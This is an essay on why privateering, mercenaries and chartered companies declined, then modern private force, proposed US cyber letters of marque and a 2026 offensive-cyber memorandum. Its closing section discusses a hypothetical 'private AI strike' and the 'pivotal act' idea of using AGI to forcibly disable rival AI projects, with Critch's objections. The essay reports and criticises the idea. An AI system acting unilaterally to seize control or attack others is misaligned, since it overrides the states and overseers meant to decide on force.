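In *Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering*, a draft of an article published in 2011, Hillmann and Gathmann (2010) ask why British merchants lost interest in privateering. They took every tenth entry from the admiralty's registers of letters of marque between 1689 and 1815, which gave them 2,483 commissions. They call each commission a cruise, though some ships may never have left port and others may have made several voyages under one commission. They also used prize court records, the values of 1,080 prizes, figures for British and French trade and the size of the main navies, and detailed information on merchants in Bristol.

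The commissions went to two kinds of ship. Private men-of-war hunted for prizes, and their crews usually worked for a share of the captures instead of wages. Armed traders carried cargo and paid wages, but took out a commission so they could lawfully keep any prize they happened to catch.

| War | Licensed vessels | Licensed vessels per 100 merchant ships | Private men-of-war | Prizes per licensed vessel |
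|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1739–48 | 1,191 | 16.5 | 377 | 0.34 |
| 1756–63 | 1,679 | 23.3 | 478 | 0.23 |
| 1775–83 | 2,676 | 35.5 | 805 | 0.49 |
| 1793–1802 | 1,795 | 17.9 | 216 | 0.12 |
| 1803–15 | 1,810 | 8.9 | 175 | 0.10 |

More British ships carried commissions during the Napoleonic War than during the Seven Years' War, so privateering did not simply collapse. But the merchant fleet had grown much faster than the number of commissions, and specialized raiders had become rare. Some armed traders also had a reason to want a commission that had little to do with prizes, because it exempted them from sailing in convoy.

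To explain the decline, Hillmann and Gathmann ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with several others. They related the number of privateers each year to French trade, which privateers attacked, to British trade, which offered merchants another use for their ships, and to the size of the navies. They controlled for the previous year's number of privateers, long-term trends and how much of the year Britain was at war. More French trade went with more privateers, while more British trade and a larger Royal Navy went with fewer. An increase of one standard deviation in British trade, a typical variation, went with a fall in the number of privateers equal to about 47 per cent of the wartime average.

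They mainly conclude that rising trade increased the opportunity cost of privateering, the profit a merchant gave up by sending a ship to hunt for prizes instead of trading. They calculate that changes in British and French trade explain 54 per cent of the decline after 1783 (they give more than 60 per cent in their introduction), while the growth of the navy explains only 16 per cent.

The draft's calculation seems to contain a mistake. Multiplying the estimated effects by the changes in trade gives a predicted fall of 34 vessels from British trade and almost 20 from French trade, a total of 54 vessels, which the draft treats as 54 per cent. The actual fall in the sample was from 80 vessels to 40, so trade alone predicts a larger decline than the one that happened. The navy's figure needs the same correction, since naval growth predicts a fall of about 15 vessels. Trade still has more than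 three times the navy's effect in this model, but neither percentage is a reliable share of the decline.

The regression has 121 annual observations, but the data include commissions for only 66 years. It apparently also includes years of peace, when nobody could lawfully go privateering and trade usually did better. Unless the adjustment for war removes this effect completely, the regression will overstate the importance of trade.

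The Bristol records give simpler evidence. Of the leading merchants who began trading before 1780, 83 per cent also invested in privateers, compared with 60 per cent of those who began later. The later group has only fifteen people, but the share fell similarly among the city's slave traders, from 44 per cent to under a third.

#### A cruise or a voyage?

Suppose one of these merchants had £2,000 to invest, about what ten partners spent on fitting out the *Enterprise* of Liverpool in 1779. He could send out a private man-of-war and split the prizes equally with the crew, or he could put the money into the slave trade. Going by Hillmann and Gathmann's figures for revenues and profits, slave traders made a profit of about 12 per cent on their costs in the 1770s and 13 per cent in the 1790s.

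The table assumes that private men-of-war took every prize, which is generous to them because armed traders took some too.

| | 1775–83 | 1793–1802 |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes per private man-of-war | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Median value of a prize | £7,455 | £2,240 |
| Expected value of prizes | £12,100 | £2,240 |
| Owners' half | £6,100 | £1,120 |
| Profit or loss on £2,000 from privateering | £4,100 profit | £880 loss |
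| Profit on £2,000 from the slave trade | £240 | £260 |

The first column probably overstates how profitable privateering was. It counts everything a ship captured during a whole war but the cost of only one cruise, and three cruises would have used up almost all of the owners' £6,100. But the prize values are in 1700 prices, which understates them. Neither problem is large enough to explain the difference between the two wars.

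The slave trader's profit hardly changed, while the expected value of prizes fell by more than 80 per cent. On these figures, merchants gave up privateering mostly because it had become a bad investment, and only slightly because each pound earned more in trade. Trade did offer them many more places to invest, but explaining their decision by "opportunity cost" emphasizes the smaller of the two changes.

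Prizes became scarce largely because French trade collapsed. By 1797 French exports had fallen to 36 per cent of their level before the Revolution, mainly because France had lost most of its colonial trade. The Royal Navy helped keep French merchant ships in port and made British trade safer. Hillmann and Gathmann find that after 1784 a larger navy was associated with fewer enemy captures of British slave ships. Because the navy affected both what a merchant could earn by trading and what he could capture, it is hard to separate the effects of trade and naval power on the decline in privateering. The published article, *Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering* (Hillmann and Gathmann 2011), is more balanced and concludes that the growing maritime economy mattered as much as British naval power.

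Their study fills part of the gap that Thomson left. By 1815 few British merchants specialized in taking prizes, and during the four decades of peace at sea that followed, nobody could make a living from it. Lord Clarendon could agree to abolish privateering in 1856 without asking Parliament partly because few people with a stake in it remained to object.

But merchants who no longer want commissions need a treaty only to stop foreign privateers. In a letter to Queen Victoria that Thomson quotes, Palmerston reasoned that Britain had the most trade for privateers to attack and a navy that could do privateers' work. He also recalled that French privateers fitted out in foreign ports had badly hurt British commerce in the last war. The growth of trade therefore gave Britain a motive for the ban as well as making its own privateers less attractive.

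The argument does not fit the United States well. American shipowners sent out hundreds of privateers in the War of 1812, while British privateers were disappearing. By 1856 the United States had a great deal of trade to protect, yet its government still insisted on its right to commission privateers.

### Monitoring, warships and crowded seas

Other economists have asked what privateers could do for a government more cheaply than its own navy. Alexander Tabarrok, in *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers*, describes privateering as contracting out, because the government still set the incentives and the limits. He links its decline in the United States to the difficulty of monitoring privateers. Captures were much easier to reward than blockade or convoy duty, so a navy that needed more blockades and convoys had good reason to employ its own officers.

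This fits Parrillo's account of the American navy after 1883 but is much less helpful for explaining the abolition of privateering in 1856. Navies had blockaded ports and escorted merchants for generations while privateers attacked trade. The difficulty of monitoring privateers explains why a government would not use them for everything, but not why it would stop using them to attack trade, the one job they did well.

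Specialized warships made private battle fleets impractical because owners could not recover the cost through trade in peacetime. An eighteenth-century owner could add guns and men to a merchant ship, send her to attack other merchant ships, and return her to trade when the war ended. An ironclad could not carry cotton profitably, so no private owner would have kept one ready for the next war. Specialized warships did not, however, rule out raiding by converted merchant ships.

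Hillmann and Gathmann find little evidence that the navy's supporters persuaded the government to restrict privateers. If efficiency drove the change, the people pushing for it should have been naval officers who wanted the money and the men. These officers had a grievance, because privateers employed between 11 and 14 per cent of Britain's maritime workforce in 1744, 1757 and 1781, while the navy was using press gangs to force men into service. But the navy's need for men did not grow faster than the merchant fleet's. The navy employed 2.1 seamen for every one in merchant ships and privateers during the Seven Years' War, but only 1.1 during the Napoleonic War.

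*State-Sponsored Violence as a Tragedy of the Commons* (Conybeare and Sandler, 1993) treats privateering as a problem of overuse. If anyone may fish in a lake, each new boat reduces everyone else's catch, but its owner considers only his own catch. Boats keep arriving until nobody makes a profit. The paper applies this model to England's privateering wars with France and Spain between 1625 and 1630, in which the shared resource was the enemy's merchant shipping.

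An invented example shows how the model works. Suppose that each privateer can expect prizes worth £10,000, minus £100 for every privateer at sea, and that a cruise costs £2,000. With forty privateers, each takes £6,000, and together they make a profit of £160,000. But a forty-first owner can still make a profit of almost £4,000, so he and others join until there are eighty, when each takes £2,000 and only covers his costs. A ruler who wanted the largest total profit would have stopped issuing commissions at forty.

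Anderson and Gifford (1995) commented on the model in *Privateering, state-sponsored violence as a tragedy of the commons*, and Conybeare and Sandler (1995) replied in the same issue in *Privateering, state sponsored violence as a tragedy of the Commons*. The comparison with fishing is limited because a fishing town wants the fish to survive, whereas a government at war wants the enemy's trade destroyed. When too many privateers chase the same ships, their investors lose money, but the enemy still loses the ships, so the government may be quite happy with the result.

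The figures that Hillmann and Gathmann collected allow a rough test of the model over a longer period. Between the wars of 1689–97 and 1702–13, the number of licensed British vessels rose from 406 to 1,343 and the prizes per vessel fell from 1.26 to 0.88, as the model predicts. The pattern did not hold after that. Prizes per vessel doubled in the war of 1775–83, when there were more privateers than ever, and fell sharply after 1793, when there were fewer. By then the number of enemy ships at sea mattered more than the number of privateers.

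Overuse also gives a ruler a reason to limit commissions but not to abolish them, and only if he shares in the profits. The British Crown gave up its last share, a tenth, in 1708. The government excluded the smallest privateers half a century later, but not to protect the earnings of the rest.

### From mercantile rivalry to industrial capitalism

Mabee thinks Thomson pays too little attention to the economy in which private force had flourished. Mercantilists, the dominant economic thinkers of the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, believed that the volume of world trade was more or less fixed, so a country could grow richer by taking trade from its rivals. Plunder was therefore a way of doing business as well as fighting. Weak states could not protect merchants, so merchants armed their own ships, which rulers needed in wartime.

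In Mabee's view, private force lost its legitimacy as this economy disappeared. Public navies began to protect merchant shipping, trade between empires replaced closed monopolies, and industrial capitalism gradually separated making money from using force. A cotton manufacturer who sold abroad had little to gain from a war that ruined his customers.

This challenges Thomson's account at a weak point. She says rulers always wanted wealth and power, but eventually learned that private force had consequences they had not intended. Yet rulers knew about those consequences long before the Declaration of Paris. James I executed Raleigh in 1618 after complaints from Spain, and Sweden and the Dutch Republic tried to give up privateers against each other in 1675. If knowledge had been enough, the Declaration could have come two centuries earlier. Mabee can explain the delay, because until trade no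 longer depended on private violence, rulers who understood its consequences still had good reasons to accept them.

The history of the East India Company supports Mabee too. Rival British merchants helped end its Indian monopoly, and once the company stopped trading, it was hard to justify a private corporation owning an army.

But the argument describes a long change better than it explains any particular decision. Mabee's detailed analysis covers sea power between about 1650 and 1750, and much happened in the century between then and the ban. In 1856 Russia and the Ottoman Empire, which had little modern industry, accepted the end of privateering, while the commercial and rapidly industrializing United States refused. The chartered companies of the 1880s appeared at the height of industrial capitalism. For mercenaries, the order is almost the reverse of the expected one. Prussia, a mostly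 agricultural country that had only begun to dismantle serfdom, stopped recruiting foreigners in 1813, while Britain, the first industrial nation, was still hiring them in 1854.

### The three practices compared

These explanations make different predictions about when private force should end, who should push for this and who should resist. Comparing them cannot be a strict test because, as Thomson acknowledges, the practices were not independent of one another. They are therefore closer to one case than to three. Still, some of the predictions fail clearly enough to make the comparison useful.

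| Explanation | When should private force end? | Who pushes, and who resists? | Privateers | Mercenaries | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from other states | After it causes serious disputes | Foreign governments push; citizens and investors resist | Good for the 1856 ban, but a government led the resistance | Good for the US law of 1794; poor for Prussia in 1813 | Poor for India; good after the Jameson Raid |
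| Better returns from trade | When prizes pay less than trade | Merchants leave; few resist | Good for Britain after 1783; poor for the United States | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Monitoring and specialized ships | When navies need more than raiding | Naval officers push; shipowners resist | Good for the United States after 1883; too late for 1856 | Poor, since hired regiments did the same work as native ones | Partial, since London could not supervise company employees but kept them on |
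| Overuse | When too many ships chase too few prizes | Rulers who share the profits seek limits; newcomers resist | Fits the earliest wars; predicts limits, not a ban | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Industrial capitalism | As industry and free trade grow | Commercial powers push; monopolists resist | Mixed, since Britain led but the United States refused | Poor, since Prussia changed before Britain | Good for 1813 and 1833; poor for the 1880s |

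For privateers, the best explanation combines two of these. Falling returns explain why British merchants had mostly stopped hunting for prizes by 1815, and pressure between states explains why governments banned the practice four decades later. If privateering had still been profitable, Clarendon would have faced angry investors in Bristol and Liverpool over the ban. But falling returns alone did not require a ban, since Britain could have stopped issuing commissions, as it did in the Crimean War, and left other states free to issue theirs.

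In 1856 the most important resistance to a ban on privateering came from a government that wanted to keep privateers for strategic reasons. Thomson's argument needs one adjustment to fit this case, because she expects foreign governments to demand a ban and private interests to resist it. The dispute was more between states with large navies and a state without one than between states and their own people.

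None of the five explains why armies stopped hiring foreigners. Avant's account of defeat and reform fits Prussia much better, and the moral objection that Percy describes may have contributed somewhat. Thomson's explanation fits the laws that stopped citizens from serving abroad, especially the American one.

Companies are the hardest case for Thomson's explanation. She argues that foreign governments forced Britain to settle who was sovereign in India, and they did help to settle it. In 1786 Lord Cornwallis, the new governor-general, complained that the East India Company's confused legal position made "many difficulties" in negotiations with other countries. Parliament declared the Crown's sovereignty in 1813, and treaties with France and the Netherlands recognized it the next year. But Parliament had already given ministers control of the company's wars in 1784, and its inquiries into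 the company, which began in 1766, were largely about money. Phillips and Sharman's argument that conquest cost more than it earned explains those decisions better.

The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its territory mainly because of the United States, but the case does not seem to fit her explanation well. Washington had not complained about violence by the company. Britain worried that the company was too weak to hold the territory, which is almost the opposite of private force escaping control. In 1866 Fenians, Irish nationalists based in the United States, crossed the border to attack Canada, and British officials feared that American settlers and soldiers would follow. Three years later the company agreed to surrender its rights for £300,000 and a share of the land.

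The Jameson Raid fits her argument far better, because a company's attack set off a quarrel between great powers. But it happened a quarter of a century after the date by which she considers such companies defunct.

The cases also suggest how governments overcame opposition at home, a question Thomson left open, and the answer differs in each case. British privateering had lost most of its investors before the ban, so there was little opposition. Prussian officers who preferred foreign recruits lost their influence after Jena. Company shareholders had valuable legal rights and friends in Parliament, and in India, Canada and Southern Rhodesia they received compensation by agreement or by law. The United States outlawed private war in 1794 but often could not enforce the law, because much of the public sided with the people who broke it.

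## Private force since 1945 and the return of the letter of marque

For a generation after 1945, the private soldiers who worried governments most were foreigners fighting in newly independent African states. In the early 1960s, European and southern African mercenaries fought for Katanga, a copper-rich province that was trying to leave the Congo. In 1976 Angola tried thirteen captured mercenaries, most of them British, and shot four. African governments wanted international law to treat mercenaries as criminals, but the rule they obtained in 1977 was much weaker.

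### Who counts as a mercenary

Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, denies mercenaries the right to be combatants or prisoners of war. A government that captures an enemy soldier normally can't prosecute him just for fighting, but it can prosecute a mercenary. A privateer's commission once gave his crew much the same protection that soldiers have.

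The definition is narrow because a person must meet all six of the conditions that the ICRC lists:

1. Someone recruited him, at home or abroad, specifically to fight in an armed conflict.
2. He takes a direct part in the hostilities.
3. He fights essentially for private gain, and one side has promised him substantially more than it pays its own soldiers of similar rank and function.
4. He is neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory that a party controls.
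5. He does not belong to the armed forces of a party.
6. No state outside the conflict has sent him on official duty as a member of its armed forces.

A 1997 contract shows how easily a company can avoid this definition. The government of Papua New Guinea agreed to pay Sandline International, a British-run company, $36 million to help retake a copper mine from separatists on the island of Bougainville. Sandline brought in foreigners to fight, and most people would have called them mercenaries. But the contract made them "special constables", which was meant to place them within the country's own forces, so they would not have met the fifth condition. Article 47 probably would not have applied anyway, because it covers wars between states and some wars of national liberation, and Bougainville was a civil war. The plan collapsed when Papua New Guinea's army, which resented it, detained Sandline's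 men and sent them home.

The third condition is difficult to prove. The British government thought the definition unworkable partly because a prosecutor would have to establish why a man fought. Thomson left motive out of her own definition for the same reason. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, quotes Geoffrey Best's joke that the definition is so easy to escape that anyone who can't "deserves to be shot – and his lawyer with him".

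A contractor who falls outside the definition benefits less than the joke implies. Unless he belongs to a state's armed forces, he is usually a civilian, and an enemy can prosecute a civilian who fights.

Article 47 also leaves governments free to hire mercenaries. As *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* explains, being a mercenary does not in itself violate the Geneva Conventions or their protocols. An African convention of 1977 and a United Nations convention of 1989 do make it a crime. The UN convention extends the definition to people recruited to overthrow a government or break up a state, even in peacetime, and forbids its members to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries. It had only 37 parties in 2021, and the United States, Britain and Russia were not among them. Few African states have passed their own laws to control individual mercenaries or military companies, according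 to the chapter *Crime of Mercenarism*.

In 2008 seventeen states, including the United States, Britain and China, agreed on the Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had sponsored. It accepts that governments hire private military companies and sets out what international law already requires of the states that hire them, the states where they work and the states where they are based. A government may not, for example, put a contractor in command of a prisoner-of-war camp. The document also recommends good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it. More than fifty states now support it, but it is not a treaty and creates no new obligations.

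### Four private forces

Early in 1995, rebels of the Revolutionary United Front came within about twenty miles of Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone. The military government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company that employed many veterans of the apartheid-era army. With a few hundred men and a handful of helicopters, the company drove the rebels away from the capital and then out of the main diamond fields. Its services cost the government about $35 million over 21 months. The rebels made the company's departure a condition of the peace agreement they signed in November 1996, and the company left in January 1997. That May, soldiers overthrew the newly elected president and invited the rebels to join them in government.

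This is some of the best modern support for Parrott's view that contractors could fight better than a weak state's own army. But Sierra Leone had security only while Executive Outcomes stayed. South Africa, embarrassed by the company's wars, passed a law in 1998 requiring its citizens to get permission before selling military services abroad, and the company soon closed. The law resembled the nineteenth-century restrictions on foreign service, but it targeted companies as well as individuals.

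American contractors in Iraq mostly cooked, drove and built things for the army, but thousands carried guns. One contractor, Blackwater, guarded American diplomats for the State Department. On 16 September 2007 its guards opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy junction in Baghdad, and killed 17 people, by the Iraqi government's count. Iraq could not prosecute them because the occupation authorities had exempted contractors from Iraqi law in 2004. American juries convicted four of the guards, one for murder, and President Donald Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

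The State Department had chosen the guards' mission, but the guards themselves decided to shoot. Because the U.S. government had hired the men and flown them to Baghdad, it could hardly dismiss the killings as the attempt of private gentlemen, as James I's advisers had proposed for the Virginia Company. Even so, the victims' families had to rely on American prosecutors and ultimately on the president.

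At sea, shipowners began hiring armed guards after Somali pirates started seizing large merchant ships for ransom. Flag states, the countries where ships are registered, changed their rules to allow this, and Britain began licensing armed guards in 2011. The International Maritime Bureau, which tracks piracy, counted 237 Somali attacks that year and only 15 in 2013. Pirates almost never succeeded against ships with armed guards, but warships were also patrolling the area, and crews were sailing faster and stringing razor wire along their decks, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the guards caused.

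A guard of this kind resembles a sailor on an eighteenth-century armed merchant ship. But the sailor could help capture an enemy ship and sell her, whereas the guard earns a fixed fee and may fire only in defence. The shipowner decides whether to hire the guard, who may carry a gun only if the flag state allows it.

A shooting in 2012 shows why it matters whether a guard works for a state. Two Italian marines protecting a tanker, the *Enrica Lexie*, killed two Indian fishermen whom they apparently took for pirates. India wanted to try the marines, but in 2020 an international tribunal ruled that they had immunity as Italian officials and that Italy owed India compensation. A private guard would have had no such immunity, and his government would not automatically have owed compensation.

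Wagner, a Russian force, first fought in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and later in Syria, Libya, the Central African Republic and Mali, among other places. Russian law prohibited mercenary service, and Wagner's founder, the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, denied any link to it until September 2022. In February 2018 its fighters joined an attack on a base in eastern Syria where American soldiers were stationed with local allies. According to James Mattis, the American defence secretary, Russian commanders assured the United States that the attackers were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of them. Russia avoided a direct clash with the United States, but the fighters died because it had disowned them. Raleigh had run much the same risk of being disowned in Spanish America.

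Wagner was much less private than it looked. It used heavy weapons from the Russian army, and President Vladimir Putin later said the state had paid it about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered such groups to sign contracts placing themselves under its authority. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused, and on 24 June his men mutinied. They occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several Russian aircraft and drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow before he called them back. He died in a plane crash two months later.

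Emperor Ferdinand II had also been unable to dismiss Wallenstein safely. But Wallenstein had raised his army with his own lands and credit, while Prigozhin depended on the state for money and shells, so the Russian government could take over most of his force once he backed down.

| | Who decided to use force? | Who owned the weapons? | Who answered for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Outcomes, 1995–97 | Sierra Leone's government | Partly the government, partly the company | Sierra Leone's government; South Africa later restricted such companies |
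| Blackwater in Iraq | The State Department chose the mission; guards chose when to fire | Mostly the company | The United States, which prosecuted four guards and then pardoned them |
| Guards against Somali pirates | The shipowner, with the flag state's permission and only in defence | The security company | The guard and his employer, under the flag state's law |
| Wagner, 2014–23 | Mainly the Russian government, though Prigozhin had a lot of freedom | Largely the Russian state | Nobody while Russia denied controlling it |

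Of the four forces, Wagner comes closest to a state army in ownership, but not in decision-making, because Prigozhin had so much freedom. It did the most damage to the modern arrangement because Russia largely controlled it without accepting responsibility for it.

### After the mutiny

The Russian defence ministry moved many of Wagner's men into Africa Corps, a new force under its own command. When Wagner announced in June 2025 that it was leaving Mali, Africa Corps stayed. Russia had largely replaced a deniable force with an official one, although Wagner still kept its name and many of its businesses in the Central African Republic.

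Other governments continued to hire private force. In 2025 Haiti's government hired Vectus Global, a company owned by Blackwater's founder, Erik Prince, to help attack gangs with drones. That December the US Treasury sanctioned a network that had recruited former Colombian soldiers for Sudan's civil war. The soldiers were mercenaries in the ordinary sense, but Article 47 would again have been hard to apply to them because the conflict was a civil war.

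By late 2026 the United States was preparing to hire companies to attack foreign criminals' computers. Some members of Congress wanted to go further and revive privateering.

### Letters of marque for cartels and hackers

The US Congress has not authorized letters of marque since the 1860s, although the Congressional Research Service notes that members have occasionally proposed them against terrorists, pirates and hackers. Representative Tim Burchett of Tennessee introduced the *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* in the House in February 2025. Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the same measure in the Senate that December, and said in a statement titled *Patriots of the Caribbean* (2025) that cartels have replaced corsairs.

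The comparison has some historical basis, since Congress authorized privateers against Tripoli in 1802 and Algiers in 1815. But those privateers hunted ships and had to bring their captures before a court. The cartel bills would let the president commission "privately armed and equipped persons and entities" to seize people and property anywhere outside the United States. The president alone would determine who belonged to a cartel and had committed an act of aggression. Captors would have to post a bond, but the bills mention no prize court and don't specify who would keep the property. They also don't require the consent of the country where a seizure takes place. If a commissioned team kidnapped a man in Mexico, the Mexican government would have good reason to treat it as an attack by the United States.

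Neither bill had left committee by June 2026, according to the bill trackers PolicySoup and wtfvote.us. Representative David Schweikert has proposed similar letters against foreign "scam farms", whose frauds his bill defines as acts of war. The National (2026) quotes Bruce Payne, who builds cybersecurity software and thinks that the United States "would get more capability for less". Governments said much the same about privateers, and they were often right when privateers were used to attack trade.

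On 15 July 2026 Lee introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* in the US Senate. It would let the president commission private hackers to disrupt foreign "cyberthreats" and seize their assets, including cryptocurrency. The president would have to name each target in a public registry. Hackers would have to post a bond, keep a log of their operations for five years and avoid knowingly attacking Americans. If Congress revived letters of marque for use on land, at sea, in the air or in space, the president could let holders of cyber letters operate there too.

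The bill is less clear about who would keep the recovered money. The president could require hackers to hand over up to 15 per cent of what they recovered, to pay for bounties. People without a letter who supplied useful information could receive up to 5 per cent of the assets recovered. Leftover government funds would go to victims of crime. Senator Mike Lee's office, in *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), describes this as "splitting the profits with the federal government". But one of the bill's stated purposes is to return stolen money to American victims, and it does not specify how to divide the rest between the victims and the hackers. If a hacker recovered $1 million that a gang had stolen from a pensioner, the hacker and the pensioner would both have a claim to it.

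In 1812 a prize court would have settled such a question, and could also have made the captors pay for a wrongful seizure. Lee's bill creates no such court, and it bars lawsuits over anything a letter expressly authorizes. Criminals often run their attacks through computers they have broken into, so an American hacker attacking a gang might destroy a server that belongs to a hospital in a friendly country, along with the hospital's records. The hospital could not sue in an American court if the letter had expressly authorized the attack. But the American law would not bind the courts of the hospital's own country, and that country's government could take the matter up with Washington, as Prussia did with Britain when it seized the Silesian loan.

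James Madison defended the Constitution's ban on states issuing letters of marque partly because the whole nation would have to answer for the hostilities they caused. Lee's bill only partly addresses this concern. It keeps the power to issue letters with the federal government, but a hacker with a letter against a named group could still choose, within his instructions, which of its computers to attack and when, and the country would face the consequences.

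PolicyRisk's tracker still listed the bill as introduced in September 2026. That month, *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) described it as "going nowhere". All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

### The August 2026 memorandum

In its March 2026 cybersecurity strategy, the White House promised to "unleash the private sector", but Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said soon afterward that he was not talking about companies running an offensive campaign (Defense One, 2026). On 12 August, Trump signed a memorandum that authorized companies to carry out offensive operations, but only under government control.

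The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) creates a programme run by two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. The government vets a company and signs a contract with it. The company then proposes an operation to spy on, disrupt or destroy a foreign criminal group's computers. The two directors consult each other and other agencies, and must approve the operation in writing before the company acts. If the operation goes beyond what they approved, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, the company must stop and report it immediately.

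The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. They may require a company to keep a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. The memorandum does not provide for prizes or mention letters of marque.

| | American privateer, 1812 | Lee's cyber bill | August 2026 memorandum |
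|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | One commission for a cruise or longer | A letter covering named threats | Written approval for each operation |
| Targets | Mainly enemy merchant ships | Foreign people and groups on a public list | Foreign criminal groups that are not part of a government |
| Pay | Prizes | An unspecified share of recovered assets, and bounties | Not settled |
| Bond | $5,000 or $10,000 | Required; the president sets the amount | Optional; at least $1 million |
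| Review afterward | Prize court | A log, but no special court | Reports to the government and a yearly evaluation |

CNN called the companies "cyber privateers", but Hardy rejects the label, and the table supports him. The companies would be contractors who would need approval for every target and could keep nothing under the memorandum's terms. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) also describes government contracts and approved targets.

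Private interests could still influence whom the government attacks. A participating company may sign commercial agreements with other businesses, collect information about threats to them and use it to propose operations. A bank that had lost money to a gang could take its complaint to such a company, which would ask the government for permission to strike back. The bank would be a little like the medieval merchant who asked his king for a letter of marque, except that the merchant recovered his loss, while the bank would get only the disruption of the gang.

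Under the memorandum, officials also assume that a foreign group is independent unless clear intelligence shows that it is part of a government or wholly directed by one. Some criminal hackers work partly for states, so officials could easily misjudge a group. If they approved an attack on a gang that turned out to be a branch of Russian intelligence, Russia would treat it as an attack by the United States. Washington could not plausibly blame the company, because the memorandum requires companies to carry out every operation on the government's behalf and under its supervision.

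Supporters want to use companies because the government has too few forces of its own, which is also why kings wanted privateers. Hardy cites the writer Tom Uren, who argues that the FBI can pursue only the most important criminal groups and that military and intelligence hackers have other priorities. But Hardy doubts that the best companies will join, because they would take on legal risks for no obvious reward and the programme excludes the state-linked hackers who do the most damage. British merchants abandoned privateering once it became a bad investment, and American technology companies have even more profitable things to do.

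The main American law against hacking makes an exception for law enforcement, and the administration reads it as covering a company that works for the government. The legal risk is that no court has tested this reading. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* adds that the United States has usually conducted such operations under military or intelligence powers, and that companies may not want to attack drug cartels.

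The directors had until 11 October to write the programme's operating procedures. Four days after that deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was choosing people to lead the programme but had not resolved how to pay or protect companies.

### Is the monopoly eroding?

Barrett-Taylor and Ford argue in *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of “War as a Service”* that states are losing their exclusive control of force, apparently with their own consent. They are more concerned with software than with hired gunmen. Armies once owned the weapons they bought, but now rent computing power, data analysis and AI from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir. A supplier can change its software or let a licence expire, and a failure in its data centre can disable a military system. In their view, a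 government can't replace such a company as easily as it can dismiss a mercenary, because it also uses the company's computers to collect taxes.

Barrett-Taylor and Ford show that private ownership has returned to a part of war that states had largely controlled. This weakens Thomson's picture of 1900, in which states owned the armies they used, and fits Parrott's view that the wholly state-run army was an exception. One could reply that governments have always bought weapons from private suppliers, and that buying a service does not give the seller the right to start a war. Thomson's tests help to separate the two claims.

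Their evidence shows much less about who decides to use force. Sierra Leone's government chose to fight the rebels, the State Department chose to send armed guards to Baghdad, and two officials in Washington would have to approve each operation under the August memorandum. The maritime guards have more freedom, but only to defend a ship. Barrett-Taylor and Ford rely on Weber's definition, under which contracting alone does not break the state's monopoly.

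The monopoly on external violence is stricter because it also bars states from licensing private attacks. Lee's bills, which Congress has not passed, would reverse that ban more directly than any cloud contract, since they would again let private people attack foreigners for a share of the proceeds. Russia weakened the duty to answer for private violence when it used Wagner and denied doing so, but after nearly losing control of the force, it brought most of it under its defence ministry.

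The reply still understates the risk of dependence, because a supplier can sometimes prevent an attack. In 2022 Ukraine wanted to use sea drones against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite service there. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused because he did not want the company to be complicit in a major escalation of the war. The planned attack was lawful, but a private businessman in another country withheld the communications Ukraine wanted to use for it. Musk had no comparable power to order an attack, and Ukraine later struck the fleet by other means.

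## Would a private AI strike reverse the settlement?

Musk could only withhold a service, but a company with sufficiently powerful AI might be able to attack on its own. A private AI strike is a company's use of AI, on its own authority, to disable or coerce targets in other countries. A company might disable its foreign rivals' projects, for example, because it believes they are about to build something catastrophically dangerous, or just a better product. No company is known to have carried out such a strike. One would clearly break the rule that only states may decide to use force abroad, but the rule could survive.

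### The "pivotal act"

The idea of such a strike comes from writing on AI safety. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI is AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. Yudkowsky thought developers did not know how to "align" such a system, or make it safe. He also thought that within two years of the leading developer gaining the power to destroy the world, five others would have that power too, and that the leader could not stop them by holding back or by building a weak, harmless system. He therefore argued that while only a few developers had AGI, one of them would have to perform a "pivotal act", an action large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AGI.

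Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is destroying the chips that AI runs on. He says he does not advocate this and uses it only to show how powerful the AI would have to be. His main point is that the task is hard, because an AI strong enough to perform a pivotal act could also kill everyone if its builders had made a mistake. He does not say that the actor must be a company, and a government could also perform a pivotal act. A company that attacked its rivals only to protect its sales would not be performing one.

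The AI researcher Andrew Critch had criticized the idea two months earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to agree.

Critch accepts much of the argument. He thinks AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of the other projects would probably build an unsafe system if the world let them all continue. But he denies that the leading company must therefore attack them. Long before the company had AGI, it could show its evidence to influential outsiders, who could help regulate the technology.

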